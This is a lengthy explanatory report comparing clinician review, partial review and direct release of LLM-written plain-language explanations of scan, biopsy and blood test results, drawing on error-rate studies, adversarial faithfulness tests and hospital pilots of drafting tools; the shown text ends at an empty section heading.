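# Clinician review or direct release of AI-written explanations of test results

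## How an AI-written explanation reaches a patient

A scan, biopsy or blood test produces a technical document that a clinician uses to decide what to do next. Hospitals have begun to use large language models (LLMs) to turn these documents into plain language for patients. An LLM is software trained on large amounts of text that produces new text from instructions and source material. Here, the source report is the signed result, and the explanation is the text the model writes from it. In some hospitals, a clinician reads every explanation before the patient does. In others, the software sends explanations directly to patients, or rules select which ones a clinician must see first.

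Patients seem to find the rewritten reports easier to understand. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. Patients gave the rewritten texts an average score of 4.04 for understandability, against 2.16 for the originals, and for CT scans the reading level fell by about six school grades. The patients' scores measure how well they felt they understood, which is weaker evidence than a comprehension test. Still, radiologists write for the clinician who requested the scan, and in most places they have no time to write a second version for patients.

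### One scan and its explanation

Take an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who has never smoked and has had a cough for two months. Her family doctor requests a chest CT. That doctor is the ordering clinician, the licensed professional who requests a test and acts on its result. A radiologist looks at the images, dictates a report and signs it:

> CT CHEST WITHOUT CONTRAST. Indication: persistent cough. Findings: 6 mm solid noncalcified nodule in the right lower lobe. No evidence of pneumonia. No pleural effusion. No mediastinal or hilar lymphadenopathy. Heart size normal. Impression: Solitary 6 mm pulmonary nodule, indeterminate. Recommend repeat CT in 12 months.

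The recommendation is ordinary. The Fleischner Society (2024), an international group of chest specialists, has a table for nodules found by chance, last revised in 2017. For a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm in a low-risk patient, the society advises a CT at 6 to 12 months, after which the clinician should consider another at 18 to 24 months.

A correct explanation might read:

> Your doctor asked for this scan because of your cough. The radiologist, the doctor who read the scan, saw a small spot, called a nodule, in the lower part of your right lung. It is 6 millimeters across, a little less than the width of a pencil. We cannot tell from this scan what the spot is. The radiologist recommends another CT scan in 12 months to see whether it has changed. The radiologist saw no pneumonia, no fluid around your lungs and no swollen lymph nodes in your chest. Your heart is a normal size.

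Even this text adds a little, since the radiologist mentioned no pencil and gave no reason for the repeat scan. Such additions are harmless, and an explanation needs some of them, but they can differ only slightly from hallucinations. If the model had written that nodules of this size are nearly always harmless, that would be a hallucination on a strict reading, because nothing in the source report supports it, even though many doctors would say something similar in the consulting room. If the model had dropped the sentence about the repeat scan, that would be an omission, and probably the most dangerous mistake here, because the remaining text would read smoothly and the patient would have no reason to book a scan.

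### Who can check it, and when

Sign-off means that a named clinician reads the explanation, edits it if needed and approves it before the patient sees it. When a radiologist does this for a scan, or a pathologist for a biopsy, the approval comes from the person who made the diagnosis. The radiologist can also review the explanation before any other clinician. If the software drafts it as she finishes her report, she can compare the two while the images are still on her screen. She would immediately notice if the explanation put a nodule in the wrong lung, but she may know little about the patient beyond the line on the request form.

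The signed report then goes to the ordering clinician's inbox. He may already write a result comment, a note attached to the result to explain it to the patient. Under sign-off by the ordering clinician, the model drafts this note and he approves it. He can't check the wording against the images, but he knows the patient, which matters for nodules. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules* ties the choice of follow-up to the clinician's own view of whether the patient's cancer risk is low or high. If he remembers something worrying in the family history, he might want a different plan, and the explanation would have to change too.

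Under direct release, no clinician reads the explanation before the patient does. Someone may find a mistake later, perhaps when the patient calls to ask about it, but by then she may have acted on it. An error that remains when the patient reads the explanation is a residual error. Sign-off can leave residual errors too, since a busy reviewer can miss them.

Under partial review, rules or software decide which explanations a clinician must read and which go out at once. A hospital could release explanations of normal results and hold any that concern a possible tumor. Or a second program could compare each explanation with its source report and stop any with errors, such as one that says 12 weeks where the report says 12 months.

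### Scans, biopsies and blood tests

These models fit the three kinds of result unevenly, because the person who signs the report is often a stranger to the patient.

In radiology, the radiologist signs the report and the ordering clinician usually discusses it with the patient. Patients and ordering clinicians appear to prefer this arrangement. *Patients’ and Providers’ Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients* (van den Broek-Altenburg, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 patients and 94 ordering providers at one academic medical center in the northeastern United States. About 86% of the patients and 89% of the providers thought that information about an imaging report should come from the ordering provider. Two-thirds of the providers did not want a radiologist or a radiologic technologist to communicate results to their patients, though 46% favored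 giving patients a simplified version of the report. The survey was small and did not include radiologists, who are themselves divided. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Hardner, 2026) names Keith Hentel of NewYork-Presbyterian Weill Cornell as an advocate of radiologists talking directly with patients, while others see the radiologist's role as advising other doctors.

Act 112, a Pennsylvania law in force since 2018, partly bypasses the ordering clinician by requiring direct notice to the patient of a significant abnormality that needs follow-up within three months. The notice need not contain the report or even name the finding. The law would not cover a nodule with a repeat scan due in 12 months.

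A pathologist signs the biopsy report but will probably never meet the patient. The surgeon, oncologist or family doctor who arranged the biopsy explains the report. The stakes are higher in pathology because a biopsy report is often where a cancer diagnosis first appears in writing. TechTarget's *Should cancer diagnoses come from the patient portal?* describes a survey of more than 2,400 cancer patients at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, of whom 75% wanted to hear such a diagnosis from a clinician. Habit may explain part of this preference, since most of them had heard their first diagnosis that way, and 54% of the patients who had learned of theirs online preferred to do so again.

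For most blood tests, an analyzer produces a number and the laboratory verifies it, but no physician writes a narrative about the patient's result. So there is usually nobody in the radiologist's position to sign an explanation, and the job falls to the ordering clinician or to no one. Some laboratory results can also upset patients much more than others. The center that van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues studied released cholesterol and clotting results directly to patients, but held results for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases so that a provider could talk to the patient. This form of partial review predates language models, though it applied to the results themselves rather than to explanations of them.

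### Pushed, requested, or in a chat

A hospital can provide an explanation to every patient or produce one only when a patient asks. Three Belgian hospitals have chosen the first approach. ICT&health's *AI vertaalt medische verslagen naar klare taal* reports that their tool provides a plain-language version next to the medical report, starting with rheumatology and kidney patients at the hospital group ZAS, who account for about 40,000 reports a year. Providing explanations automatically reaches patients who would never think to ask for one. It also produces many explanations that nobody reads, which a clinician must still check if sign-off is required.

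A requested explanation is written after the patient opens her result and asks for help with it. Clinicians have fewer of these to check, but the patient is waiting at her screen, and reviewing the explanation first means telling her to come back later.

Both of these are fixed texts, so a clinician can read one in full and know exactly what the patient will see. In a chat, the patient can go on to ask whether the nodule is cancer or whether she should cancel her holiday, and no one can approve an answer before she has typed the question. If a clinician had to approve each answer before she saw it, the chat would become a slow exchange of messages. The research mostly concerns fixed texts. Alabed and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with chatbot dialogues, so their figures do not apply to chat.

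Patients can also put their results into an LLM themselves, without using the hospital's software. Hardner describes how Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, did this with his own scan results and learned that he was probably fine but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. The Belgian hospitals offer their tool partly so that patients do not have to paste medical data into ChatGPT.

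### The source report usually arrives first

In the United States, patients can generally see the source report as soon as the ordering clinician can. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, and the regulations have applied since April 2021. According to ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from the federal health IT office that wrote the regulations, providers must respond promptly when a patient requests results but need not make them available unprompted, so the law is not quite the immediate-release mandate that many descriptions call it. ONC adds that a policy of holding laboratory results for any length of time so that the ordering clinician can review them first would likely count as interference. So would a delay after the patient has logged in to the patient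 portal, the website or app where she sees her records. Many hospitals now post all results immediately. Requiring sign-off on explanations therefore delays only the explanations, and the patient may well read the raw report first.

One exception lets a clinician withhold a particular patient's result to reduce a risk to life or physical safety, though ONC does not accept blanket delays on that ground. State law can also impose a wait. Texas holds certain results for 72 hours. Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception* notes that the federal rule then applies in full. Federal officials proposed changes to the information-blocking rules but left them out of the regulation they published in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

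Patients use this access quickly. After the Mayo Clinic ended a 36-hour hold on radiology reports in January 2022, outpatients who opened their report within a day of its release did so after a median of 1.1 hours, according to *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). Nationally, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) found that 58% of people who had a test in the past year had looked at results online before hearing from their provider. Two-thirds of these early readers said that they understood the results well or very well. A separate analysis of the same survey, reported in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026), put the share who understood poorly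 at only 6.6%.

For the woman with the nodule, this could mean that the radiologist signs the report at 2:00 p.m. and she reads the word "indeterminate" by 3:15. Her doctor is seeing patients until 6:00. If the explanation needs his approval and he doesn't clear his inbox until the next morning, she will have the radiologist's report overnight without the explanation.

### The case for each model

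Supporters of sign-off argue that LLMs make mistakes patients cannot spot, and that a clinician should review each explanation before the patient sees it until someone shows that this is unnecessary. Alabed and colleagues estimate that 0.9% of rewritten reports contain clinically significant errors, based on only two studies. Patients also seem to want clinician review. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* summarizes 40 interviews about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, in which nearly all interviewees insisted that a clinician review the draft before it is sent.

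Those who want the radiologist to review the explanation point out that she has just read the images and can check it against them. She can also approve it with the original report, so the patient gets both at once.

The argument for having the ordering clinician review the explanation is that he knows the patient and decides what happens next. He will also answer her questions, so the explanation should match what he intends to tell her.

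One argument for direct release is that patients already have the source report through the portal, so holding back the explanation leaves them with only the harder text or sends them to a public chatbot. Clinicians' time is another. Mark Helbert, cited by ICT&health on the Belgian project, says that workload makes it unfeasible to rewrite reports by hand, and reading every AI-written version would also take time.

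Advocates of partial review want clinicians to spend their review time where a mistake would do the most harm. They would say that a doctor should review the explanation of a new cancer diagnosis but doesn't need to approve a sentence about normal cholesterol. The 6 mm nodule is harder to classify because it is neither normal nor urgent, so whoever writes the rules has to decide whether its explanation needs review.

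## Errors that AI-written explanations contain

Some errors in an explanation are much easier to spot than others. The table uses the invented report on the woman with the 6 mm nodule.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "You have a small spot in your right lung. You need another scan in 12 months." | The radiologist could not tell what the spot was, and the explanation leaves this out. |
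| Hallucination | "The spot has not grown since your last scan." | The source report mentions no earlier scan. |
| Wrong side or size | "There is a 6-centimeter spot in your left lung." | The nodule is in the right lung and a tenth of that size. |
| False reassurance | "The scan found only a harmless spot." | The radiologist called the nodule indeterminate. |
| False alarm | "The scan found a tumor in your lung." | The radiologist did not call it a tumor. |
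| Added advice | "Ask your doctor to arrange a biopsy." | The radiologist recommended only a repeat CT. |
| Copied error | "There is a small spot in your right lung," when the nodule is in the left | The radiologist dictated the wrong side and the model repeated it. |

These errors overlap. The word "harmless" is both a hallucination and a false reassurance. But an explanation can reassure falsely even if every statement in it is true. If it began with the normal heart and clear lymph nodes and mentioned the spot only in half a sentence at the end, the woman might reasonably conclude that she was fine. A reviewer who only checked each fact would approve it.

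Added advice is hard to classify as an error because much of it is sensible. Few doctors would object if a model told patients to call with any questions. But *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* reports a single hallucination among 60 explanations of heart ultrasound reports, in which the model wrote that the patient needed a pacemaker. It had inferred this from an isolated fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

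An AI-written explanation can copy an error from the source report even when the model has done what the hospital asked. Radiologists dictate their reports, and they or the speech-recognition software sometimes get a word wrong. An ordering clinician who compared the explanation with the source report would find that they matched. The radiologist could catch the mistake if she still had the images open. Software can also check source reports for errors, but in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, the model DeepSeek-R1 found only 39 of 64 errors when given no worked examples.

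Researchers also have to decide how serious each error is. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports*, a conference abstract by Serna, Sohn and Yu from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a five-point accuracy scale. An explanation scored 1 if it missed the key findings or described a shrinking mass as growing, and 2 if it gave the wrong size or location for a major finding. It could still score 4 if it misstated how confident the radiologist was. That seems lenient for a nodule, where the radiologist's uncertainty is most of what the report conveys.

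Serna and colleagues tested three prompts with OpenAI's o3-mini on 20 synthetic reports containing 99 findings. In the longest prompt, they told the model not to add words such as "small" or "harmless" and not to infer next steps. Each prompt still produced one finding with a clinically significant hallucination. A reviewer would also have to read closely to notice the differences between the report and the explanation in their printed example. The radiologist had written that an aneurysm (a bulge in the aorta) had not significantly changed in size. The explanation omits this and gives a size of about 50 mm. That figure is not in the matching passage of the source report, though it could come from elsewhere in the report.

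### What the 1% figure covers

The largest collection of evidence is a review by Alabed and colleagues, which covers 38 studies. In 32 of them, medical professionals rated the explanations, typically with three raters per study. The 121 raters, two-thirds of them radiologists, gave average scores of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They were less comfortable about release. In the few studies that asked, the average score was 3.93 for suitability to send to patients and 3.79 for having no potential for harm.

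Seventeen studies assessed error rates, counting inaccurate, missing or fabricated information. Alabed and colleagues pooled 13 of them and got a rate of 7.2%. The raw rate is lower, at 4.5% (353 of 7,774 explanations), presumably because their statistical method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. The studies also used different rating systems, so an error in one might not have counted in another.

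The figure of about 1% covers only clinically significant errors, those that could change the diagnosis or its severity. It comes from 38 errors in 4,037 explanations in two studies. These appear to be two 2024 papers whose explanations add up to exactly 4,037. In *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues), eight physicians read 1,982 explanations and judged 15 unsafe. In *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence* (Park, Oh and colleagues), ChatGPT rewrote 685 spine MRI reports in three formats each, producing 2,055 explanations. If these are the two studies, about half of the evidence concerns spine scans from a single hospital.

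The rate of serious errors may well have fallen since these two studies, because both used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Park and colleagues chose it because the public knew it and could use it for free, and they wanted the results checked with GPT-4. Across the review, 35 of the 38 studies used OpenAI's models, most often GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 4.77 for accuracy, compared with 4.09 for GPT-3.5.

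Even the newest models in the review by Alabed and colleagues are not current. One study, by Bai and colleagues, supplied 6,174 of the 12,922 explanations, using OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to the review's table of studies. The reports came from patients with known tumors, and both models misread medical terms and hallucinated, according to Radiology Business' *Chatbots offer patients more appropriate MRI explanations than experts, study shows*. No study in the review followed explanations in real-world use. A hospital that wants an error rate for a current model would have to measure it on its own reports.

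Other publications report less favorable figures. The narrative review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* puts clinically relevant hallucinations and distorted qualifiers at about 2% to 7% of outputs. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists judged the output accurate 85% of the time. According to AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients*, 69 of the 90 ratings that three emergency radiologists gave to explanations by o1 were "extremely accurate" or "very accurate." These figures don't contradict the 1%, because an explanation can fall short of "very accurate" without containing an error that would change a diagnosis.

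### Testing models with altered reports

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve small but important words in their explanations. They started with the impressions, or concluding sections, of 13,801 CT and MRI reports from three public collections. A program replaced words using a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. "Mild" could become "severe", and "adenoma", a benign tumor, could become "adenocarcinoma", a cancer. The program also changed measurements, such as from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. The versions ranged from one replaced term to as many as 16. In a separate test, the program deleted whole points from the impression, starting with the one that contained the most medical terms.

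If the program changed "right" to "left" in the nodule report, a good model would write "left lung". A model that wrote only "a spot in your lung" would produce the same sentence for both versions, and the test would record a miss.

Paschali and colleagues sampled 300 of the 13,801 reports and had six models explain them: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's medical model MedGemma, and three open general-purpose models, Llama 3.3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. With two prompts and five levels of alteration, the models produced 36,000 texts, which GPT-5 then judged.

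GPT-5-mini did best, but 28% to 30% of its explanations contained a hallucination when the program had replaced terms. The rates were 35% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 42% for MedGemma and over 60% for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Deleting points led to fewer hallucinations, which appeared in 14% to 18% of GPT-5-mini's explanations.

GPT-5-mini failed to reflect 8.1% of the changed disease terms, but 23.7% of the changed anatomical terms, 22.3% of the changed terms expressing certainty and 21.2% of the changed descriptors, such as "substantial". It missed changes to the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases, though a patient with a nodule would probably care more about that word than about any other in the report.

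Hospitals should not expect these rates from ordinary reports. A radiologist would be unlikely to sign a report with 16 wrong words, and a model may invent things while trying to make sense of one. The scoring may also have overcounted misses, because a program searched GPT-5's list of changes for each replaced term and could overlook a change that GPT-5 had described in other words. The test also scores models on how faithfully they copy the report, so a model with a perfect score would pass every dictation error on to the patient.

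Two resident radiologists and GPT-5 checked 105 explanations written by GPT-5-mini, and at least two of the three judges found hallucinations in 66 of them (63%). That is about twice the highest rate GPT-5 recorded for the same model in the main test, so GPT-5 may have undercounted them there. The radiologists also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on hallucinations was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, lower than on any other measure.

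Paschali and colleagues counted any new finding, description or recommendation as a hallucination. Of the 100 hallucinations they sorted by type, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the source report did not support, 15 were added reasoning, 12 were added expressions of confidence and only two were invented diseases. Reviewers should therefore check the advice most carefully. But the follow-up category does not distinguish a suggestion to see the doctor from a recommendation for surgery, so the count is a poor measure of harm.

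### Too much emphasis, or too little

Four neuroradiologists in Colorado saw no invented findings in GPT-4's explanations of 30 neuroradiology reports, and their complaints were mostly about emphasis. Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025) generated the explanations in October 2023 for *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*. Each neuroradiologist rated every explanation, and in 100 of the 120 ratings (83%), they thought the explanation represented the source report extremely well or very well.

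Raters of GPT-4's explanations reported missing information in 5% of ratings, too much emphasis on minor findings, such as mild sinus disease and kidney cysts, in 12%, and too little emphasis on significant findings in 18%. GPT-4 played down blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots, among other findings. It called a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck", and described a brain volume at the 6th percentile as "a bit below average". The prompt included an instruction not to downplay or exaggerate anything.

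In 10% of ratings, the neuroradiologists thought the explanation would definitely or probably lead patients to a wrong conclusion. That is about ten times the Sheffield figure for clinically significant errors, but it measures the risk that patients will misunderstand, and each rating is one person's opinion. The study is also small, and the model it used is three years old.

Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) carries the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's account of its work with much smaller models, of one to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accessibility experts rewrote 50 Spanish reports derived from family-medicine cases in plain language, three times each, and the researchers used these texts to train and test four families of models. All four removed clinical details that patients need and invented or altered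 data. They also produced fragmented sentences and abrupt jumps, which are rare in the studies of larger models. The account gives no error rates, and the texts were clinical cases rather than test results. The findings are a useful warning for a hospital that prefers a small model it can run on its own computers, but they have little bearing on large commercial models.

### Pathology and blood tests

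There is less research on pathology reports. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found 23 studies in which models simplified medical documents. Thirteen dealt with radiology reports, five with pathology reports and five with discharge summaries. Some studies that include pathology are very small. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, for example, covers five documents, one of them a pathology report.

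A much larger study, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Pathology Reports*, had two chatbots rewrite 1,134 reports. The reading level fell from about 13th grade to 8th, but the average length rose from 81 words to 192 with one chatbot and 145 with the other. Some of the extra words define terms that the pathologist left undefined, but a reviewer has to check all the added text. Longer explanations are not always more complete. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists at a cancer hospital compared short and full-length explanations of 30 lung cancer reports and rated the short ones higher for both correctness and completeness. The pattern was different for colorectal cancer.

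Pathology reports contain some details that patients cannot be expected to question, such as whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue. If an explanation gets this wrong, a patient may believe the whole tumor was removed when it was not. The radiology figures do not measure how often this happens.

None of the 23 studies in the scoping review is classed as dealing with laboratory results, although other research may have covered them. The definitions are also hard to apply to blood tests. If a liver enzyme is 52 and the laboratory's upper limit is 40, the source report contains those two numbers and perhaps a flag. An explanation that mentions alcohol, medication or a fatty liver as possible causes goes beyond the report, but without such additions it would tell the patient almost nothing. A reviewer would have to judge the additions against medical knowledge and the patient's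 history.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

If a hospital sent 40,000 explanations a year and 0.9% contained a clinically significant error, 360 patients would receive one. Whether that is acceptable without review depends on the kind of error. If the woman with the nodule reads that she has a tumor, she will probably spend a frightening evening before she calls her doctor and the mistake is corrected. If she reads that the spot is harmless, she may skip the repeat scan, and if the nodule is one of the few that are cancerous, it could keep growing unnoticed. If the explanation names the wrong lung, there may be little harm, since the next CT will show both.

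The expected harm from a type of error is roughly its frequency, times the chance that the patient acts on it before anyone corrects it, times the damage if the patient does. Most research measures only the frequency. An average error rate can also hide differences between types of scan, and Sterling and colleagues found that safety varied significantly between them. A hospital could lower its average error rate by adding thousands of explanations of normal chest X-rays, without making explanations any safer for patients with nodules.

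There is little evidence on what patients do with a wrong explanation. Sunshine and colleagues asked four patient volunteers to name the main point of each report, first from the source report and then from the explanation. In 6% of comparisons, the explanation moved the patient's answer further from the radiologist's. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a UCSF survey, using invented cases, in which simplified reports improved comprehension and reduced anxiety. Reduced anxiety is welcome when the explanation is right, but a falsely reassuring explanation may make the patient less likely to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

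Patients also misread source reports. In the Colorado study, when volunteers had only the source report, 40% of their answers did not match the radiologist's view of the main point. With the explanation, 27% did not match. A hospital deciding on direct release should therefore count the misunderstandings that explanations prevent as well as those they cause. However, the volunteers were four people reading about strangers' scans, so the study cannot show how many patients would miss a follow-up appointment with or without an explanation.

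## Sign-off by the ordering clinician and the time it takes

An ordering clinician usually signs off on explanations in the same electronic inbox where they receive test results and patient messages. Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, can get roughly 500 messages in a week and works until 9:30 p.m. to keep up, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*. If checking an explanation takes longer than writing a result comment from scratch, doctors like him will probably soon stop doing it. Even if checking is quicker, it adds work for the many results that currently get no comment.

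### From the inbox to the patient

The signed CT report for the woman with the nodule arrives in her doctor's inbox, and the software drafts a result comment for him. He reads the report first, which he has to do anyway to decide about the repeat scan, and then compares the draft with it. He can send the draft as it is, edit it or discard it. Here he would probably add a sentence on who will book the next CT, because the model doesn't have that information. If he discards the draft, he can write his own comment or send none, which leaves her with only the radiologist's report.

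Stanford Health Care in California built a tool that drafts comments on blood tests, scans and biopsies. Using the tool is optional, but a physician must review each draft before it goes to the patient. Armitage (2025), in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*, describes two early trials in which ten primary care physicians used it for a month and then 24 used it for another two months.

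Blood tests complicate sign-off because the results of a single order can arrive at different times. One Stanford clinician complained that the tool wrote the comment again whenever a new result came in, even though the earlier results already had comments. The clinician then has to work out which parts of the draft are new.

### Stanford's pilot

Between January 13 and March 31, 2025, Stanford offered the tool to primary care clinicians in its faculty and community practices, in two waves four weeks apart. Stanford chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run it because the model responded quickly, followed the prompt closely and wrote comments that resembled clinicians' own. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports what the clinicians thought of the tool.

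Of the 244 clinicians who used the tool at least once, 93 (38%) answered a survey after four or eight weeks. Their median estimate was that it saved 1.1 minutes per result, with estimates ranging from 5.0 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes added. About 85% found the tool easy to use, 71% thought it made them more efficient and 72% thought it improved the quality of their explanations. Only 54% thought it was ready for broad use, although 83% expected to keep using it themselves.

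These figures probably make the tool look better than it is. 151 users did not respond to the survey, and clinicians who gave up on the tool early had little reason to. The 1.1 minutes is also an estimate from memory. Armitage wrote in January 2025 that Stanford planned to analyze data on time saved and on how often physicians used the drafts, but Shah and colleagues report only the survey and leave measuring time to future evaluations.

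Most of the complaints were about content. In the free-text answers, 13 of 16 comments on accuracy were negative, as were 6 of 11 on completeness. One clinician wrote that the tool left some labs "not addressed or incorrectly addressed." Such problems affect review time as well as safety. To notice that a draft has skipped an abnormal potassium level, clinicians must read through the results themselves, so the draft saves them typing but very little reading. They can save more time by reading less carefully, but they may then miss errors.

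The time saved also depends on what the draft replaces. One clinician already used a "dotphrase", stored text inserted by typing a short code, and found the AI draft slower. Inserting a stored sentence for a normal cholesterol result takes a few seconds, so a draft is unlikely to be faster. A draft is more useful for a long imaging report, where the clinician would otherwise have to put several findings into plain language. However, more respondents found the tool useful for laboratory results (72%) than for imaging (63%), perhaps because primary care doctors see so many blood tests.

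The pilot offers almost no evidence on biopsies. Only two free-text comments concerned pathology. Both were neutral, and one came from a clinician who didn't have enough experience with such results to judge. Shah and colleagues list the shortage of pathology results among the study's limitations, along with its restriction to primary care. An oncologist explaining a new cancer diagnosis might spend much longer on each draft, or might prefer to phone the patient.

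### Nine seconds at Memorial Hermann

Memorial Hermann Health System in Houston uses Art, an assistant built into the electronic health record from the software company Epic. Art drafts a comment while the clinician is looking at a laboratory or imaging result. Memorial Hermann piloted the feature in one clinic in December 2025 and quickly extended it. Memorial Hermann (2026) announced in September that Art had helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages to patients. Clinicians who started with Art's draft saved an average of nine seconds per result comment, and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results.

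Epic published the same text on its own website. The figures therefore come from the product's seller and a customer that has publicly backed it, and no outside researcher was involved.

Nine seconds per message is a small saving. If all 55,000 messages were result comments, the total would be about 137 hours, spread over roughly nine months and a whole hospital system. The saving per message is also only about a seventh of the 1.1 minutes that Stanford's clinicians estimated. The two figures need not match, because the hospitals used different tools and one figure is an average while the other is a median. But research on replies to patients' messages suggests that clinicians also tend to overestimate how much time drafts save them.

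The drop in follow-up messages is more impressive, but the announcement gives no baseline for it. Memorial Hermann may have compared comments that began with a draft to comments clinicians wrote from scratch in the same months. If so, the result depends heavily on which test results clinicians chose to use the draft for. A doctor might accept Art's text for a normal blood count and write his own for a suspicious mass. Patients would ask fewer questions about the blood count whoever had written the comment, and the doctor would finish that comment faster. Both figures could then look good even if Art had no effect.

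A comparison with the months before Art would avoid some of this problem, but other changes at the hospital could explain the difference. The best test would be to switch the drafts on for a random half of clinicians and count all the time they spend on results, including the time they spend reading drafts they discard.

If the 32% reduction in follow-up messages holds up, it could matter as much as the nine seconds. Suppose one comment in four used to prompt a follow-up message that took two minutes to answer. A 32% reduction would then save nearly ten seconds per comment. However, one clinician in the Stanford pilot reported using the tool less because patients who received AI-drafted comments wrote back with more questions. This one impression doesn't refute the hospital's count, but it is a reason to seek an explanation for it.

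### Feeling faster and being faster

Hospitals have used LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages for longer than they have used them for result comments, and researchers have timed that work. In both tasks the clinician reads a draft, corrects it and sends it, although a patient's message may contain a vague question about a new symptom, while a result comment starts from a report the clinician already has.

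Patricia Garcia, Stephen Ma and colleagues ran one of the first of these studies at Stanford, over five weeks in July and August 2023. According to Armitage (2024), in *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine*, the 162 participating clinicians worked in primary care and gastroenterology. They used the drafts for 20% of replies on average, and spent as long as before reading, answering and acting on messages. Physician's Weekly reports that task load and work exhaustion nevertheless fell among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, with the average task load score dropping from 61.31 to 47.26.

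A randomized study at the University of California San Diego, covering 10,679 replies by primary care physicians, reached a similar result in 2024. Some physicians had access to AI drafts from the start, others got it later, and a third group worked without them. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), physicians with access spent significantly more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. Even so, UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication* credits the drafts with relieving cognitive burden, because physicians could edit a friendly draft instead of starting with a blank page.

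Both of these studies are old for this technology. Better models might save more time by reducing corrections, but the clinician would still have to read the text. A later study from a Dutch hospital helps explain why the savings are small. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. Those who kept a reasonable part of it wrote their replies faster but took longer to read before they acted, and their total time in the inbox was about the same.

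Some newer studies do find time savings. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and turnaround time fell by 6.76%. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the saving is about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out.

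An average can also obscure differences in how much time each group of staff saves. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which the drafts cut response time by an average of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds, but clinicians saved only three. Commenting on results is mostly a clinician's job, so the clinicians' figure is probably more relevant here.

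Columbia University Irving Medical Center studied Art's drafts of message replies. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool. However, turnaround across all messages rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced it. This could happen if clinicians used the drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, while the rest took longer. The researchers think the duty to review drafts was partly responsible for the rise. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, notes that the study was retrospective, so other changes at the hospital may also have contributed.

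Turnaround measures how long a patient waits, not how long a clinician works. A doctor who answers at 9:00 p.m. instead of the next morning shortens the patient's wait but works a longer day. This may have happened at Columbia, where Art did not meaningfully reduce after-hours work, and clinicians did more of it for messages that arrived outside clinic hours. TechTarget suggests that the drafts made it easier to open the inbox at night, though the researchers advised caution about the after-hours data. For the woman with the nodule, an explanation that evening would be better than one the next day, but her doctor would have to give up some of his free time to provide it.

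*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated messages or old ones with the patients' names removed. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians thought their burden had fallen.

Correcting a text at the end of a long day may be less tiring than composing one, even if it takes just as long, and a hospital might reasonably pay for the tool for that reason alone. WashU, whose medical school shares a records system with BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, says that about 70% of clinicians are satisfied with Art's help on messages. But reducing fatigue does not give clinicians more time, so a hospital that budgeted for sign-off on the assumption that each draft saves 1.1 minutes would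 probably be short of staff.

### When drafts need rewriting

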